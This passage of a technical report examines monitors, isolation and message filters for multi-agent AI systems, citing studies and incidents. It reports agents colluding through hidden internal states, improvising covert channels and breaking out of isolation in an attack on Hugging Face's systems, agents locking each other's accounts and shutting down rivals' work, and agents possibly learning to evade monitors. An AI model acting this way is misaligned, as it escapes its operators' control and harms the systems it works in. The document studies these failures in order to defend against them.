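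A monitor with a respectable AUROC can still perform poorly at a particular alarm threshold, because AUROC measures only how well the monitor ranks runs. On a public collection of 1,882 runs from other projects, Dubey's monitor had an AUROC of 0.745. But with its threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught only 4.8% of the failures, about as many as random alarms would. Most of those runs ended within three steps of the first mistake, which gave the monitor little time to gather evidence.

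Raising the model's temperature also caused problems. At a high temperature, 36% of healthy runs set off false alarms, even when the monitor's baseline came from runs at the same temperature. For a multi-agent system, the baseline should also include plenty of legitimate teamwork, such as several agents rushing to fix an outage. Otherwise, the monitor may flag any close cooperation as suspicious.

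### Adding a second check

A second check can remove many false alarms before they reach a person. If it confirmed 70% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones among the 582 in the earlier example, it would pass on 61 real alarms and 25 false ones, so 71% would be real instead of 15%. But the two stages together would miss 39 of the 100 cascades, while the first monitor alone missed 13.

This works only if the second check rarely makes the same mistakes as the first. If it confirmed half of the false alarms instead of 5%, about 248 would get through and only 20% of the remaining alarms would be real. The operator has to measure the second check's false alarm rate on runs that the first monitor has already flagged, because its rate on ordinary runs would not show this problem.

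Dubey's best second checks did not use a language model. One recalculated the total in an agent's answer from the results its tools had returned, and another checked whether the agent had made every tool call the task required. On 120 runs collected after Dubey had written the checks, together they caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms on 64 healthy runs. In an earlier comparison, the statistical monitor had raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs.

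Such checks suit tasks where a program can verify part of the work. In the code-review example, a program could confirm that a reviewer ran the tests it reported running. However, zero false alarms in 64 runs is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5%.

A fixed rule can also serve as the first alarm, such as one that flags any message on a link the channel inventory doesn't allow. Such a rule raises very few false alarms if the inventory is right, but it can't detect unwanted coupling between agents that are supposed to talk to each other.

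For those agents, a language model can read the flagged run and judge what happened. Dubey had planned for a judge that caught 90% of failures with a 2% false alarm rate, but the one he tested, based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught 55% with a 5% false alarm rate. It caught every case where the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of cases where the agent had received corrupted information. The statistical monitor caught all of the corrupted-information cases.

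This difference is useful if either check can raise an alarm, because each catches problems the other misses, but if both have to agree, most cases of corrupted information would go unreported. A check used for confirmation should recognise the same real problems as the first monitor but raise different false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash is now old, and a current judge would probably do better, but its operators should measure it in the same way.

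The graph of contacts can help a judge at this stage. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* that the kinds of failure varied with the communication structure. For example, chains of agents tended to lose information, while systems with a central coordinator tended to fail at checking the result. Their program works out the structure from the log and gives it to a judge, together with the failures common in such systems.

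With this help, a small model's score for naming the types of failure in 851 runs rose from 0.17 to 0.35, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 without the help. Liu and colleagues estimate that, for a system with a fixed structure, the small model would cost about 6% as much as GPT-5.4. A score of 0.35 is still low, and may be good enough to suggest where a person should look first, but not to dismiss an alarm automatically.

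### Looking inside the models

Some monitors examine what happens inside a model as well as what it writes. The easiest part to examine is the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has required monitoring of this reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that, according to research by Anthropic and others, written reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect a model's goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told the magazine that the company designs its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in this reasoning.

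Other monitors read the numbers a model computes internally. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) tested one in a simulated auction, where some agents were told to keep bids low and could pass these internal states to one another without any trace in the public messages. The monitor first checks whether an internal state looks different from those in normal communication. It then compares the run with a matched one without that state, to check whether the state pushed the receiving agent towards a lower bid. A third check looks for unusual features that could help explain the alarm.

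The monitor's average AUROC was 0.993 when sender and receiver ran on the same model, but 0.854 when they ran on different models, because it then had to translate between two kinds of internal state. Combining the checks in sequence greatly improved the score, as no single check scored above 0.82 for identical agents.

These results show what is possible when the operator can read the models' internal states, which customers of a commercial model usually can't do. The second check also needs a matched control for each decision it judges, which a live system would have to produce by running the decision again. Kaur and colleagues knew which pairs of agents were exchanging internal states and had to inspect only those. An operator looking for an unknown channel doesn't know which pairs to inspect.

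The test was also narrow, using small open models in one type of auction, with collusion set up by the researchers. In some of the cases to detect, the agents colluded in plain text, so the two averages don't measure how well the monitor finds hidden coordination alone. In a further test with only hidden coordination and up to 100 identical bidders, the AUROC was at least 0.917. These figures can't go into the base-rate formula, which needs the share of cases caught and the share of false alarms at a particular threshold.

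### When the monitor shares the agents' errors

A monitor built on the same model as the agents is likely to miss some of their errors, since copies of a model tend to fail on the same cases. For example, if an agent misreads an ambiguous instruction, the monitor may misread it the same way and approve the result.

Anderson adds a second reason to use a different model for the monitor. In the Hugging Face incident, a situation that led one agent to misbehave tended to have the same effect on others. A monitor reads much of the same material as the agents, so if it runs on the same model, whatever made them misbehave could also affect its judgement. Anderson argues that a monitor should always be a different model, ideally from a different family. He says that using a different model is already usual, but using one from a different family is less common.

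Nobody has established how often monitors pick up the behaviour of the agents they watch. It would still be sensible to list the monitor in the channel inventory as a reader of every message it checks. A message addressed to the monitor, such as a claim that someone has already approved an action, could then count as grounds for an alarm.

Even a monitor from another company needs testing for errors it shares with the agents. One way to test for them is to calculate Ghanem's ratio, which divides the monitor's miss rate on the agents' own faults by its miss rate on planted faults. If the ratio is 4, tests on planted faults would understate the monitor's miss rate on the agents' own faults by a factor of four.

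Using different evidence may help more than using a different model. Persuasive wording has no effect on a program that counts messages on a forbidden link or recalculates a total. *CASPIAN* is partly independent in this sense, because it turns messages into numbers and doesn't use a language model to judge whether they look harmful. But any gap in the logs would affect it and every other monitor that relied on them.

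Independence can also erode over time. Anderson warns that if developers reward agents for a task and penalise them whenever a monitor raises an alarm, the agents may learn to misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't detect. He thinks this could happen even without direct pressure to evade the monitor. It is therefore worth keeping at least one monitor out of training and comparing its alarms with those of the monitors used in training.

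### Who acts, and how quickly

An alarm only helps if somebody has the authority to act on it. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders found the agents' message board but let the run continue. After the incident, OpenAI began requiring responders to pause the activity for the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false.

Fortune reports that the monitoring tools have a separate limit of 30 minutes to send the alert after they detect something concerning. Together, the two limits allow up to an hour between detection and a pause. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in the Hugging Face attack went from running code on one machine to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours, so a pause after an hour could have prevented much of the damage. But in Google DeepMind's group of 100 agents, an exploit spread through a shared library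 in 27 minutes, so a pause after an hour would have been too late.

The new rule would have changed the outcome in June only if the alert had counted as one of the most severe. The alert began as a warning about a port sweep (a scan for open network services), which may not have looked very serious. The responders then found that agents that should have been isolated were communicating, which was much more serious. An alert's severity should therefore depend on what the investigation finds as well as on what triggered it.

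The rule also depends on responders clearing false alarms quickly. If all 582 alarms in the earlier example fell under the rule and responders cleared 80% of the false ones in time, they would still pause 99 healthy runs out of every 10,000. To decide within half an hour, responders need to see immediately which agents are involved, what those agents had read and which links the design allows.

A monitor can help responders by identifying the agent where a problem started, but they shouldn't rely on it completely. In tests on three frameworks, *CASPIAN* correctly identified that agent in 73–86% of the cascades it detected. In only 33–51% of them, it also correctly identified both the agent that relayed the cascade and the one that amplified it most. Pausing only the agent identified as the source would often leave the cascade running.

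Shutting down every affected agent can take days. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI soon halted the evaluation involved. On 23 July it reported that all work using that family of models had been shut down, but staff found another version still in use and stopped it on 29 July. A current list of running agents and the model each one uses would make a full shutdown faster.

Someone also has to be available to respond to an alarm. The attack on Hugging Face's systems began on a Saturday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI has written clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

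Less serious alarms can trigger milder responses. In Dubey's experiments, a program returned each flagged agent to the last step where it had gathered information, showed it which check it had failed and let it continue. This fixed 45% of the failures, compared with 16% when the agent just tried again. The success rate across all 120 runs rose from 52% to 73%. When a tool was broken, trying again usually produced the same bad result. In a group of agents, returning one to an earlier step would leave its messages in the others' contexts, so the operator would also have to reset every agent that had read them.

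OpenAI plans to match its responses to the severity of the alert, and eventually to have severe problems trigger an automatic shutdown. This would remove the delay, but nobody would first sort real alarms from false ones. At the rates in the earlier example, automatic shutdown would stop 495 healthy runs to stop 87 cascades. It makes more sense for alarms that are almost never false, such as those triggered by a message between agents that should have no contact.

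## Isolating agents and what it costs

Isolating agents removes channels through which they could influence each other. This prevents some coupling, whereas a monitor responds to coupling after it has appeared. But the same channels also carry warnings, corrections and useful discoveries, so an operator has to decide how much contact to remove and between which agents.

### Degrees of isolation

The strictest design allows no contact between agents. Each has its own files, tools and copy of the task, and nothing it writes reaches another agent.

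A looser design lets worker agents communicate only with a coordinator, an agent or program that hands out work and combines the results. Workers can't influence each other directly, but the coordinator can pass one worker's mistake on to the rest. The coordinator is also a shared cause of errors, because if it misunderstands the task, it will give every worker the wrong instructions.

Operators can also split agents into small groups with no contact between groups. Twelve agents in full contact have 12 × 11 = 132 one-way channels, but four groups of three have only 24. Even if the reproduction number is above 1, a behaviour that starts in one agent can spread to only two others.

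Finally, agents can answer independently and then discuss their answers. The first answers are free of influence if the system records them before the discussion starts, but the final answers are not.

| Design | Coupling it removes | Coupling that remains |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | All influence between agents | Common causes |
| Contact only through a coordinator | Direct influence between workers | Influence through the coordinator, and common causes |
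| Small separate groups | Influence between groups | Influence within groups, and common causes |
| Independent answers, then discussion | Influence on first answers | Influence on final answers, and common causes |

Common causes of synchronisation, such as a shared model, remain in every row of the table. Isolated agents can still act at the same time if one schedule starts them all.

Isolated agents may still become more alike as they work. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, gave 25 agents a range of opinions on a contested topic and had them discuss it for ten rounds. They also ran the same agents alone, with each reading only its own earlier replies. The variance of the agents' opinions fell by 44% on average when they were alone, and it ended lower still in 98 of 108 group runs. The models were small and the questions had no right answer, so the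 44% may not apply to other work. But the result is a reason not to rely on isolation to preserve differences that exist only in the agents' prompts.

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit when groups of agents wrote research proposals. Groups whose members wrote down ideas before seeing anyone else's started with the most varied ideas, and splitting agents into subgroups preserved more disagreement later on. But with GPT-5.1, the proposals stayed within much the same narrow range under every structure the researchers tried.

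### What discussion does to independent answers

Discussion after a vote can make agreement less informative. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which three agents playing different medical specialists each analysed an exam question and voted. They then read a summary of all three analyses and voted again.

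The agents were unanimous more often after the discussion. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, their unanimous final answers were right 81–94% of the time, depending on the model, if they had agreed beforehand, but only 58–63% of the time if their first votes had split two to one. Someone who saw only the final votes couldn't tell these cases apart. When the dissenting agent was the only one with the right answer, it switched to the majority's wrong answer in 59–72% of cases.

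The first votes are therefore worth keeping. Suppose a system answers the 80% of questions on which its agents agree most and refers the rest to a clinician. With the model Qwen3-32B, 15.5% of its answers were wrong when it measured agreement by the final votes, compared with 10.2% when it used the first votes. Nguyen and colleagues also found that skipping the discussion whenever the first votes were unanimous kept accuracy within 0.4 percentage points and cut the average number of model calls per question from nine to between 4.5 and 7. The tests used multiple-choice questions and fairly old models, but on a set of Vietnamese questions, agreement also became less informative when the three agents ran on different models.

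Discussion can still rescue a group whose majority starts out wrong. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model this with three rates:

- c is the chance that an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- a is the chance that it then adopts that answer as its own.
- γ is the net rate at which agents that state their own view, and see others disagree, move towards the right answer.

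When only a few agents are right, their number changes each round by a factor of

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The right answer spreads if this is above 1, which happens when c is below γ / (γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the critical value of c is about 0.55. The correct minority then grows by 27% a round if agents hide their disagreement 30% of the time, but shrinks by 17% a round if they hide it 70% of the time.

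In tests on nine models, discussion helped less the further c rose above its critical value. Telling agents to answer honestly made them hide less disagreement. But for models that reason before answering, c stayed above the critical value under every instruction, because they adopted the majority's answer so readily.

Some decisions require agents to share information because none of them has all the facts. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts all four shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that pointed to the right one. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Where possible, it is better to give every agent the full evidence at the start than to rely on discussion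 to bring it out.

### Anthropic's search for software faults

Anthropic's search for security faults, mentioned earlier, compared 45 fully connected agents with agents that had no contact with each other. The connected agents all ran Claude Mythos Preview with the same prompt, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid.

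| | Connected agents | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per fault | about 100,000 | about 310,000 |
| Where they searched | Anywhere in 15 projects | Assigned parts of the core code |
| Faults the other method missed | 254 | 9 |

These totals make the connected agents look three times as efficient, but Anthropic had told the separate agents to look in the core code, and about half of the faults the connected agents found were outside it. Agents that can move to wherever faults are easiest to find will probably find more per token even if they never exchange a message.

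Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per fault within the core code. The connected agents used 27 million tokens in total and found roughly 133 core faults, which is about 200,000 tokens per fault, compared with 310,000 for the separate agents. That gap could be partly chance, since the separate agents found only 21 faults. The 27 million also includes tokens that the connected agents spent outside the core code, so the published totals can't show which method used fewer tokens per fault within it.

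The 12 faults that both methods found make up more than half of the separate agents' total. The separate search therefore added nine faults and used 6.5 million tokens. The connected agents were still finding faults at a roughly constant rate, so they would probably have found about 60 more with another 6.5 million tokens. The separate search is still useful if its nine additional faults include a serious one that the connected agents overlooked.

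The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contact, because the connected agents also had more freedom, more tokens and a review process. A cleaner test would run 45 agents with the same freedom and token budget but no forum. Anderson points out that this task suits separate agents, since an agent that scans one part of the code can find any fault contained within that part. He expects contact to help more in real attacks, which may combine weaknesses from several places.

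### When isolation lets more errors through

Isolation helps catch errors when agents repeat the same work, but makes errors easier to miss when agents do different parts of it. Three isolated reviewers checking the same change can each catch what the others miss. If four isolated agents each write one part of a product, nobody checks the parts.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) describes the second case with a simple model. If n agents each make an error with probability p, and any error spoils the result, the result fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With four agents and a 10% error rate, that is 34%. A coordinator that catches a share d of the errors lowers p to p(1 − d), so catching three-quarters of them reduces the failure rate in this example to under 10%.

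In the model, the agents' errors are independent and the coordinator makes none. If the coordinator gave every agent a wrong instruction 5% of the time, about 14% of results would fail. That is still much better than 34%, but many of the remaining failures would affect every part of the product at once.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), a Google-led team, tested such designs on multi-step tasks. They compared 260 combinations of model, task set and design, with the same tools and total computing budget. In the independent design, a program joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In the centralised design, a coordinator divided the work and checked it. The table shows how each design changed the success rate relative to a single agent's.

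| Task | Independent agents | Central coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in a game | −70% | −50% |

The coordinator did better than independent agents on five of the six task sets, but clearly better than a single agent only in financial analysis, where agents could research different sources in parallel. In the planning game, each step depended on the previous one, so dividing the work only added messages.

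The study reports that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centrally coordinated agents by a factor of 4.4. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work caused by coordination failures. They do not compare how often the systems failed. A single agent failed on 53% of tasks on average, so no design could have failed even twice as often.

Kim, Gu and colleagues give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for the ratio of failure rates. Their average success rates imply a ratio of 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for centrally coordinated ones. Isolation without checking therefore increased failures by about a fifth, not seventeenfold.

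The independent design also provides little evidence about review panels, because it made no use of disagreement between agents. The models are old, and two of the task sets had only 20 tasks for each combination. The best-supported finding is that extra agents rarely helped when one agent could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks.

In its own tests, Anthropic found that a research system with a lead agent and several sub-agents beat a single agent by 90.2%, but it says such systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. The gain may therefore come from extra computation as much as from coordination.

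### OpenAI's stricter isolation

OpenAI had intended the agents in its July 2026 evaluation to have no contact, so its changes after the Hugging Face incident mostly enforce a design it had already chosen. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first paused all runs on its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then checked each type of work before letting it resume.

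Blocking direct internet access was not enough, because agents could get out through shared services. Under the new rules, high-risk code runs inside a virtual machine, behind two independent sets of network controls, one around the machine and one around the whole cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that these agents can still reach. If agents break through one barrier, another should still contain them.

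OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. It paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and a significant number of other workloads were waiting to move to the new environments.

Isolation accounts for only part of this delay, because OpenAI also used the time to test its models' alignment and expand monitoring. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the models it covers. Failures of isolation also cost money. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

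OpenAI still lets agents work together on some tasks through an official tool, and trains its models to use it. OpenAI believes the models' habit of improvising other channels began with this training. Training agents to cooperate in one setting may therefore make them harder to isolate in another. Operators should therefore retest their isolation when they switch models, even if the infrastructure hasn't changed.

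### Choosing how much to isolate

It is worth checking first whether one agent can do the job, since a single agent has no peers to isolate. If the job needs several, three questions help to choose a design:

1. Is independence the purpose? In evaluation, voting and review, the extra agents are useful because their answers are separate. They should have no contact until the system has recorded every answer.
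2. How much does the task need exchange? Agents that need only the same facts can receive them at the start and then work apart. If their work can simply be combined at the end, a coordinator can check it. If they need each other's results along the way, they need contact, preferably in small groups.
3. How harmful would a shared error be? If people can easily notice and undo it, there is little reason to restrict useful contact. If it could do serious damage, the system needs a final check by something that has had no contact with the group and doesn't share its model.

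The answers can differ between parts of one system, so an operator should ask the questions about each link in the channel inventory.

### A review panel

The three code reviewers are there to give independent verdicts. Each should receive the same draft, specification and test results. The operator should hide the review comments until all three verdicts are in and give each reviewer its own package cache, to close the channels found in the earlier inventory.

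If any reviewer can block a change, discussion can help reviewers work out whether an objection is right, but it shouldn't erase the original verdict. Only the first round of verdicts is independent, so a reviewer that hasn't seen any of the discussion should check the final version of an important change.

Whether isolating reviewers is worthwhile depends on the harm a missed fault would do. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 changes contain a fault, and isolation cuts the share of these that get past all the reviewers from 6% to 2%. That stops four more faults per 1,000 changes. If isolation also adds ten minutes of human work per change, perhaps to merge duplicate comments, it takes 167 extra hours in total, or about 42 for each additional fault stopped. That would be too much time for a help page but could be well justified for a payment system.

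If a fault that the reviewers' shared model overlooks could do serious harm, the panel also needs a conventional code-analysis program.

### A joint software project

Agents building one program together need to exchange information, because a change to one part can break another. Anthropic tested this by having groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours. With 80 agents, the group running Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and the group running Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few made it into the shared program. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

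Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts by each working mainly on their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still merged most of their changes. Every group produced a bad game, so a high merge rate doesn't show that the parts worked well together. Assigning roles or a chief executive in the prompt made little difference, so an operator can't rely on prompting alone to create a coordinator.

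A reasonable design is to assign each component to a small group of agents who can communicate freely with each other. The groups can use a coordinator to agree on how their components connect, and the coordinator also controls what enters the shared program. The agents that test the finished program should work from the specification and stay out of the builders' discussions, because they are there to provide an independent check.

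Blocking messages between agents that control the same system can be worse than letting them communicate freely. In another experiment, Anthropic told three agents to convert the same program, each to a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents left notes explaining their goals, agreed a truce and asked a person to step in. An operator who separates agents like these therefore has to either divide up the files and servers they can change or leave them a way to negotiate.

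## Filtering messages between agents and what it costs

A filter on a channel between agents lets only some messages through, so the agents can keep working together while their operator limits the harm they do to each other. But nearly every filter that stops harmful messages also stops some useful ones.

### Five kinds of filter

The simplest filter blocks every message from a chosen agent. This stops even influence that nobody could recognise in the text, such as the numbers that made agents more likely to name a lion. It also stops that agent's corrections and any facts that only it has. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) points out that the agent carrying out a task may need information that only an earlier agent can look up.

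In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated faults that made messages between agents go missing, arrive late or arrive incomplete. They didn't test filters, but the receiving agent loses the same information either way. About 3% of the tasks with a fault succeeded when results could reach the final agent by only one route, compared with 53% when a second route carried the same results. An operator who blocks an agent should therefore give the others direct access to the evidence the blocked agent used, such as test results.

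A content filter judges each message by what it says. It can stop an order to delete a database, but it misses harmful messages that look ordinary and blocks useful ones that look strange. Removing only the suspicious part keeps the rest of the message but can make the loss hard to notice. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, 76.2% of the failures caused by incomplete messages gave no immediate sign of a problem, compared with none of the failures where the final evidence never arrived. Some runs with the right answer may have counted as failures only because required evidence was missing. Even so, a filter should leave a visible note wherever it removes something.

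Filtering by format means replacing free text with fixed fields. A reviewer might be able to send only a file name, a line number and a type of fault. This removes most opportunities for persuasion, but it also stops the reviewer from explaining its verdict or reporting a problem the form's designer didn't foresee. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) warns that agents can hide instructions in fields such as metadata, which a filter may not scan. Even a field that accepts only three-digit numbers could carry the numbers linked to lions.

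A filter can also accept only messages from a verified source. A digital signature shows whose key signed a message and that nobody changed it on the way, which stops impersonation and tampering. Requiring signatures shuts out anyone without a key, such as a customer reporting a bug. A signature also doesn't show that the message is true or harmless. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) notes that a legitimate key holder can sign a malicious policy, and recommends dividing the keys between people and requiring two of them to approve.

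Finally, a filter can hold each message until something has checked it. This keeps any error the check can catch from reaching other agents, but it slows the work, and some messages will arrive too late. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, 73% of tasks failed when a message missed its deadline. Warnings should have a faster route, because in Vaid's experiments they worked much better before the grader had accepted a cheat. That route could use fixed fields, so that an agent can't speed up any message by calling it a warning.

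### When a filter is worth its losses

Suppose agents send 1,000 messages, of which 10 are harmful and 990 are useful. A filter blocks 90% of the harmful messages and 5% of the useful ones, so it stops 9 harmful messages and loses about 50 useful ones. It is worth using if

9 × damage done by a harmful message > 49.5 × value of a useful message.

A harmful message therefore has to do at least 5.5 times as much damage as the loss of a useful one for the filter to be worth using. If a harmful message causes ten hours of repairs and a lost useful message causes half an hour of repeated work, the filter saves 90 hours and adds about 25. If the repairs take only two hours, the filter saves 18 hours and still adds about 25, so the team would be better off without it.

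| Harmful messages per 1,000 | Share of useful messages blocked | Harmful messages stopped | Useful messages lost | Damage ratio needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 90 | 45 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5% | 9 | about 50 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | about 10 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 5% | about 1 | about 50 | 55.5 |

This calculation treats all useful messages as equally valuable, but a filter is most likely to block unusual ones, which include warnings and objections. Suppose 30 of the 990 useful messages are warnings, and the filter blocks 12 of those and 38 of the rest. It still blocks about 5% of useful messages overall, but 40% of the warnings. Operators should measure the share blocked separately for the kinds of message they most need.

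The calculation also leaves out how behaviours spread between agents. If a behaviour's reproduction number without the filter is R, it tends to die out once the filter blocks more than 1 − 1/R of the messages that carry it. That threshold is 67% for R = 3 but only 17% for R = 1.2, where a lenient filter that loses few useful messages may be enough. This assumes the filter has an independent chance of catching each copy. If it misses a certain wording every time, that wording can spread as if there were no filter.

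Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, measured what agents gain and lose when they don't receive a message. One agent drafted an answer, and a second agent answered the same question from its own evidence, with or without the draft. Across five question sets and five receiving models, the draft led the second agent to a wrong answer in 11.1% of the cases it could answer correctly alone, and in up to 32% for one combination of question set and model. In 77 of the 82 errors the researchers checked, the second agent had copied the draft's wrong answer.

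Removing wrong drafts raised accuracy by 1.7 to 10.9 percentage points, depending on the questions, while removing right ones lowered it by 20.7 to 25.4 points. Removing drafts therefore helps only if the share of removed drafts that are wrong is above

loss from removing a right draft / (that loss + gain from removing a wrong one).

For questions about databases, this is 20.7 / (20.7 + 10.9), or about 66%. For one set of questions that required combining several facts, it is about 94%. In the example of 1,000 messages, only 15% of the blocked messages are harmful, which would be far too few in either case. Most of the models are old, and the second agent always had ideal evidence. It would probably have needed the drafts more if the evidence had been poorer.

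A wrong draft can still help the agent that reads it. When Kimi K2.6 wrote the drafts for one set of questions, its wrong drafts lowered the second agent's accuracy by 23 points on questions that agent could answer alone, but raised its accuracy by 19 points on questions it couldn't. When a wrong draft helped, its reasoning usually contained the right answer, so blocking the whole message would have removed the useful steps along with the wrong conclusion.

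### Checking messages claim by claim

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, built a safeguard that checks each claim in a message separately. They started with a model of how one false claim spreads. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by round t. An agent that has adopted it drops it with probability δ each round, and each affected agent that it reads passes the claim on with probability β. The next round's probability is

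sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Π (1 − β sⱼ(t))],

where the product Π runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads. The first term covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it. For five agents that all read each other, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. An agent that reads one affected agent then has a 37% chance of adopting the claim, and one that reads two has a 1 − 0.63² = 60% chance.

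While few agents are affected, the error grows each round by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ, where ρ is the spectral radius (the size of the largest eigenvalue) of the table showing which agents read which. For five agents that all read each other, ρ is 4, so the error grows about 2.5-fold per round at first. Xie and colleagues conclude that an error grows if βρ is greater than δ.

This rule fails for one-way chains. Because ρ is always 0 in a chain, an error should never grow under the rule, but in the paper's two chain systems a planted error reached 89% and 100% of agents. For chains, an operator should use the full equation. The operator should also be careful with its values of β and δ, because Xie and colleagues fitted them to the spread of a meaningless codeword, which agents may repeat more or less readily than a false claim.

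The researchers planted an error, an outdated notice about a data source, in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six common multi-agent frameworks they tested, every agent adopted the error, even in some teams with a reviewer. On LangGraph, which has a central coordinator, an error planted in the coordinator reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached only 9.7% of them. If an operator can check only one agent's messages, the coordinator is the best choice.

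The safeguard intercepts each message and handles it in four steps:

1. A language model splits the message into single claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with a record of confirmed claims, which also shows where each came from. It marks the claim green if the record supports it, red if the record contradicts it and yellow otherwise.
3. Depending on the setting, the safeguard passes yellow claims on with a warning, checks only those from influential agents, or checks them all against outside evidence.
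4. If any claim is red, the safeguard returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite. After a fixed number of attempts, it drops claims that are still red and sends the rest.

Xie and colleagues tested the safeguard on three frameworks by adding a false claim to the agents' messages, either stated plainly or presented as company policy or an urgent security fix. The table gives the average results.

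| Safeguard | Final result free of the error | Free of the error and usable | Tokens per usable run | Seconds per usable run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents check their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| AGrail, which checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Claim by claim, yellow claims passed on | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Claim by claim, influential agents checked | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
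| Claim by claim, everything checked | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |

AGrail kept the error out of most final results, but few of those results were usable. Counting only the errors it stopped would greatly overstate how well it worked. Checking every yellow claim used 2.7 times as many tokens as passing them on, but produced only five more usable results per 100 runs. The extra checking could be worthwhile for medical advice but probably not for a draft report.

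The safeguard had little effect when it checked claims without blocking or returning any. Only 3.1% of runs then avoided the error, compared with 2.2% with no safeguard. On LangGraph, the lightest setting cut the estimated early growth of the error from 65% to 12% per round. Growth was still above zero, so the error might continue to spread in a longer run.

Every test run contained a planted error, so the results don't show how many true claims the safeguard would block in ordinary work. The researchers also built the collection of facts used for checking, and few organisations will have one that covers their agents' work so well. If a false claim enters the confirmed record, the safeguard will mark any later correction red because it contradicts the record. Agents therefore need a way to challenge confirmed claims.

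### Filtering by the receiving agent

Agents can also filter messages themselves by deciding which to believe. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the agent that any scout might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so the agent could notice when a scout contradicted the others. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

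The hidden-fact experiment described earlier required the opposite skill, because agents had to take seriously a fact that only one of them knew. Only the Mythos 5 groups did better than chance at choosing between the two options, and the other groups did worse than chance.

Anthropic argues that making agents more sceptical in general would help with the lying scout but make it harder for groups to use the hidden facts. It didn't test this, but the reasoning is sound because an agent that distrusts anything only one source reports will reject both the lie and the decisive fact. A better rule is to discount claims that other reliable sources contradict, but not claims that are unconfirmed. Under a simple version of this rule in the scout experiment, a scout was ignored once two others had contradicted it. The rule could still fail if the two contradicting scouts run on the same model and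 make the same mistake.

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured the drawbacks of making agents generally sceptical. The study simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them a malicious instruction meant to cause an explosion, which could then spread from agent to agent in new wording. Some agents had a general safety instruction. Others had a "vaccine", a false memory of handling a different malicious message safely. Each defence had a passive version, which taught agents to be wary or refuse, and an active version, which also taught them to stop the spread. In a separate test, agents received harmless but unusual requests. The results are averages over five OpenAI models.

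| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
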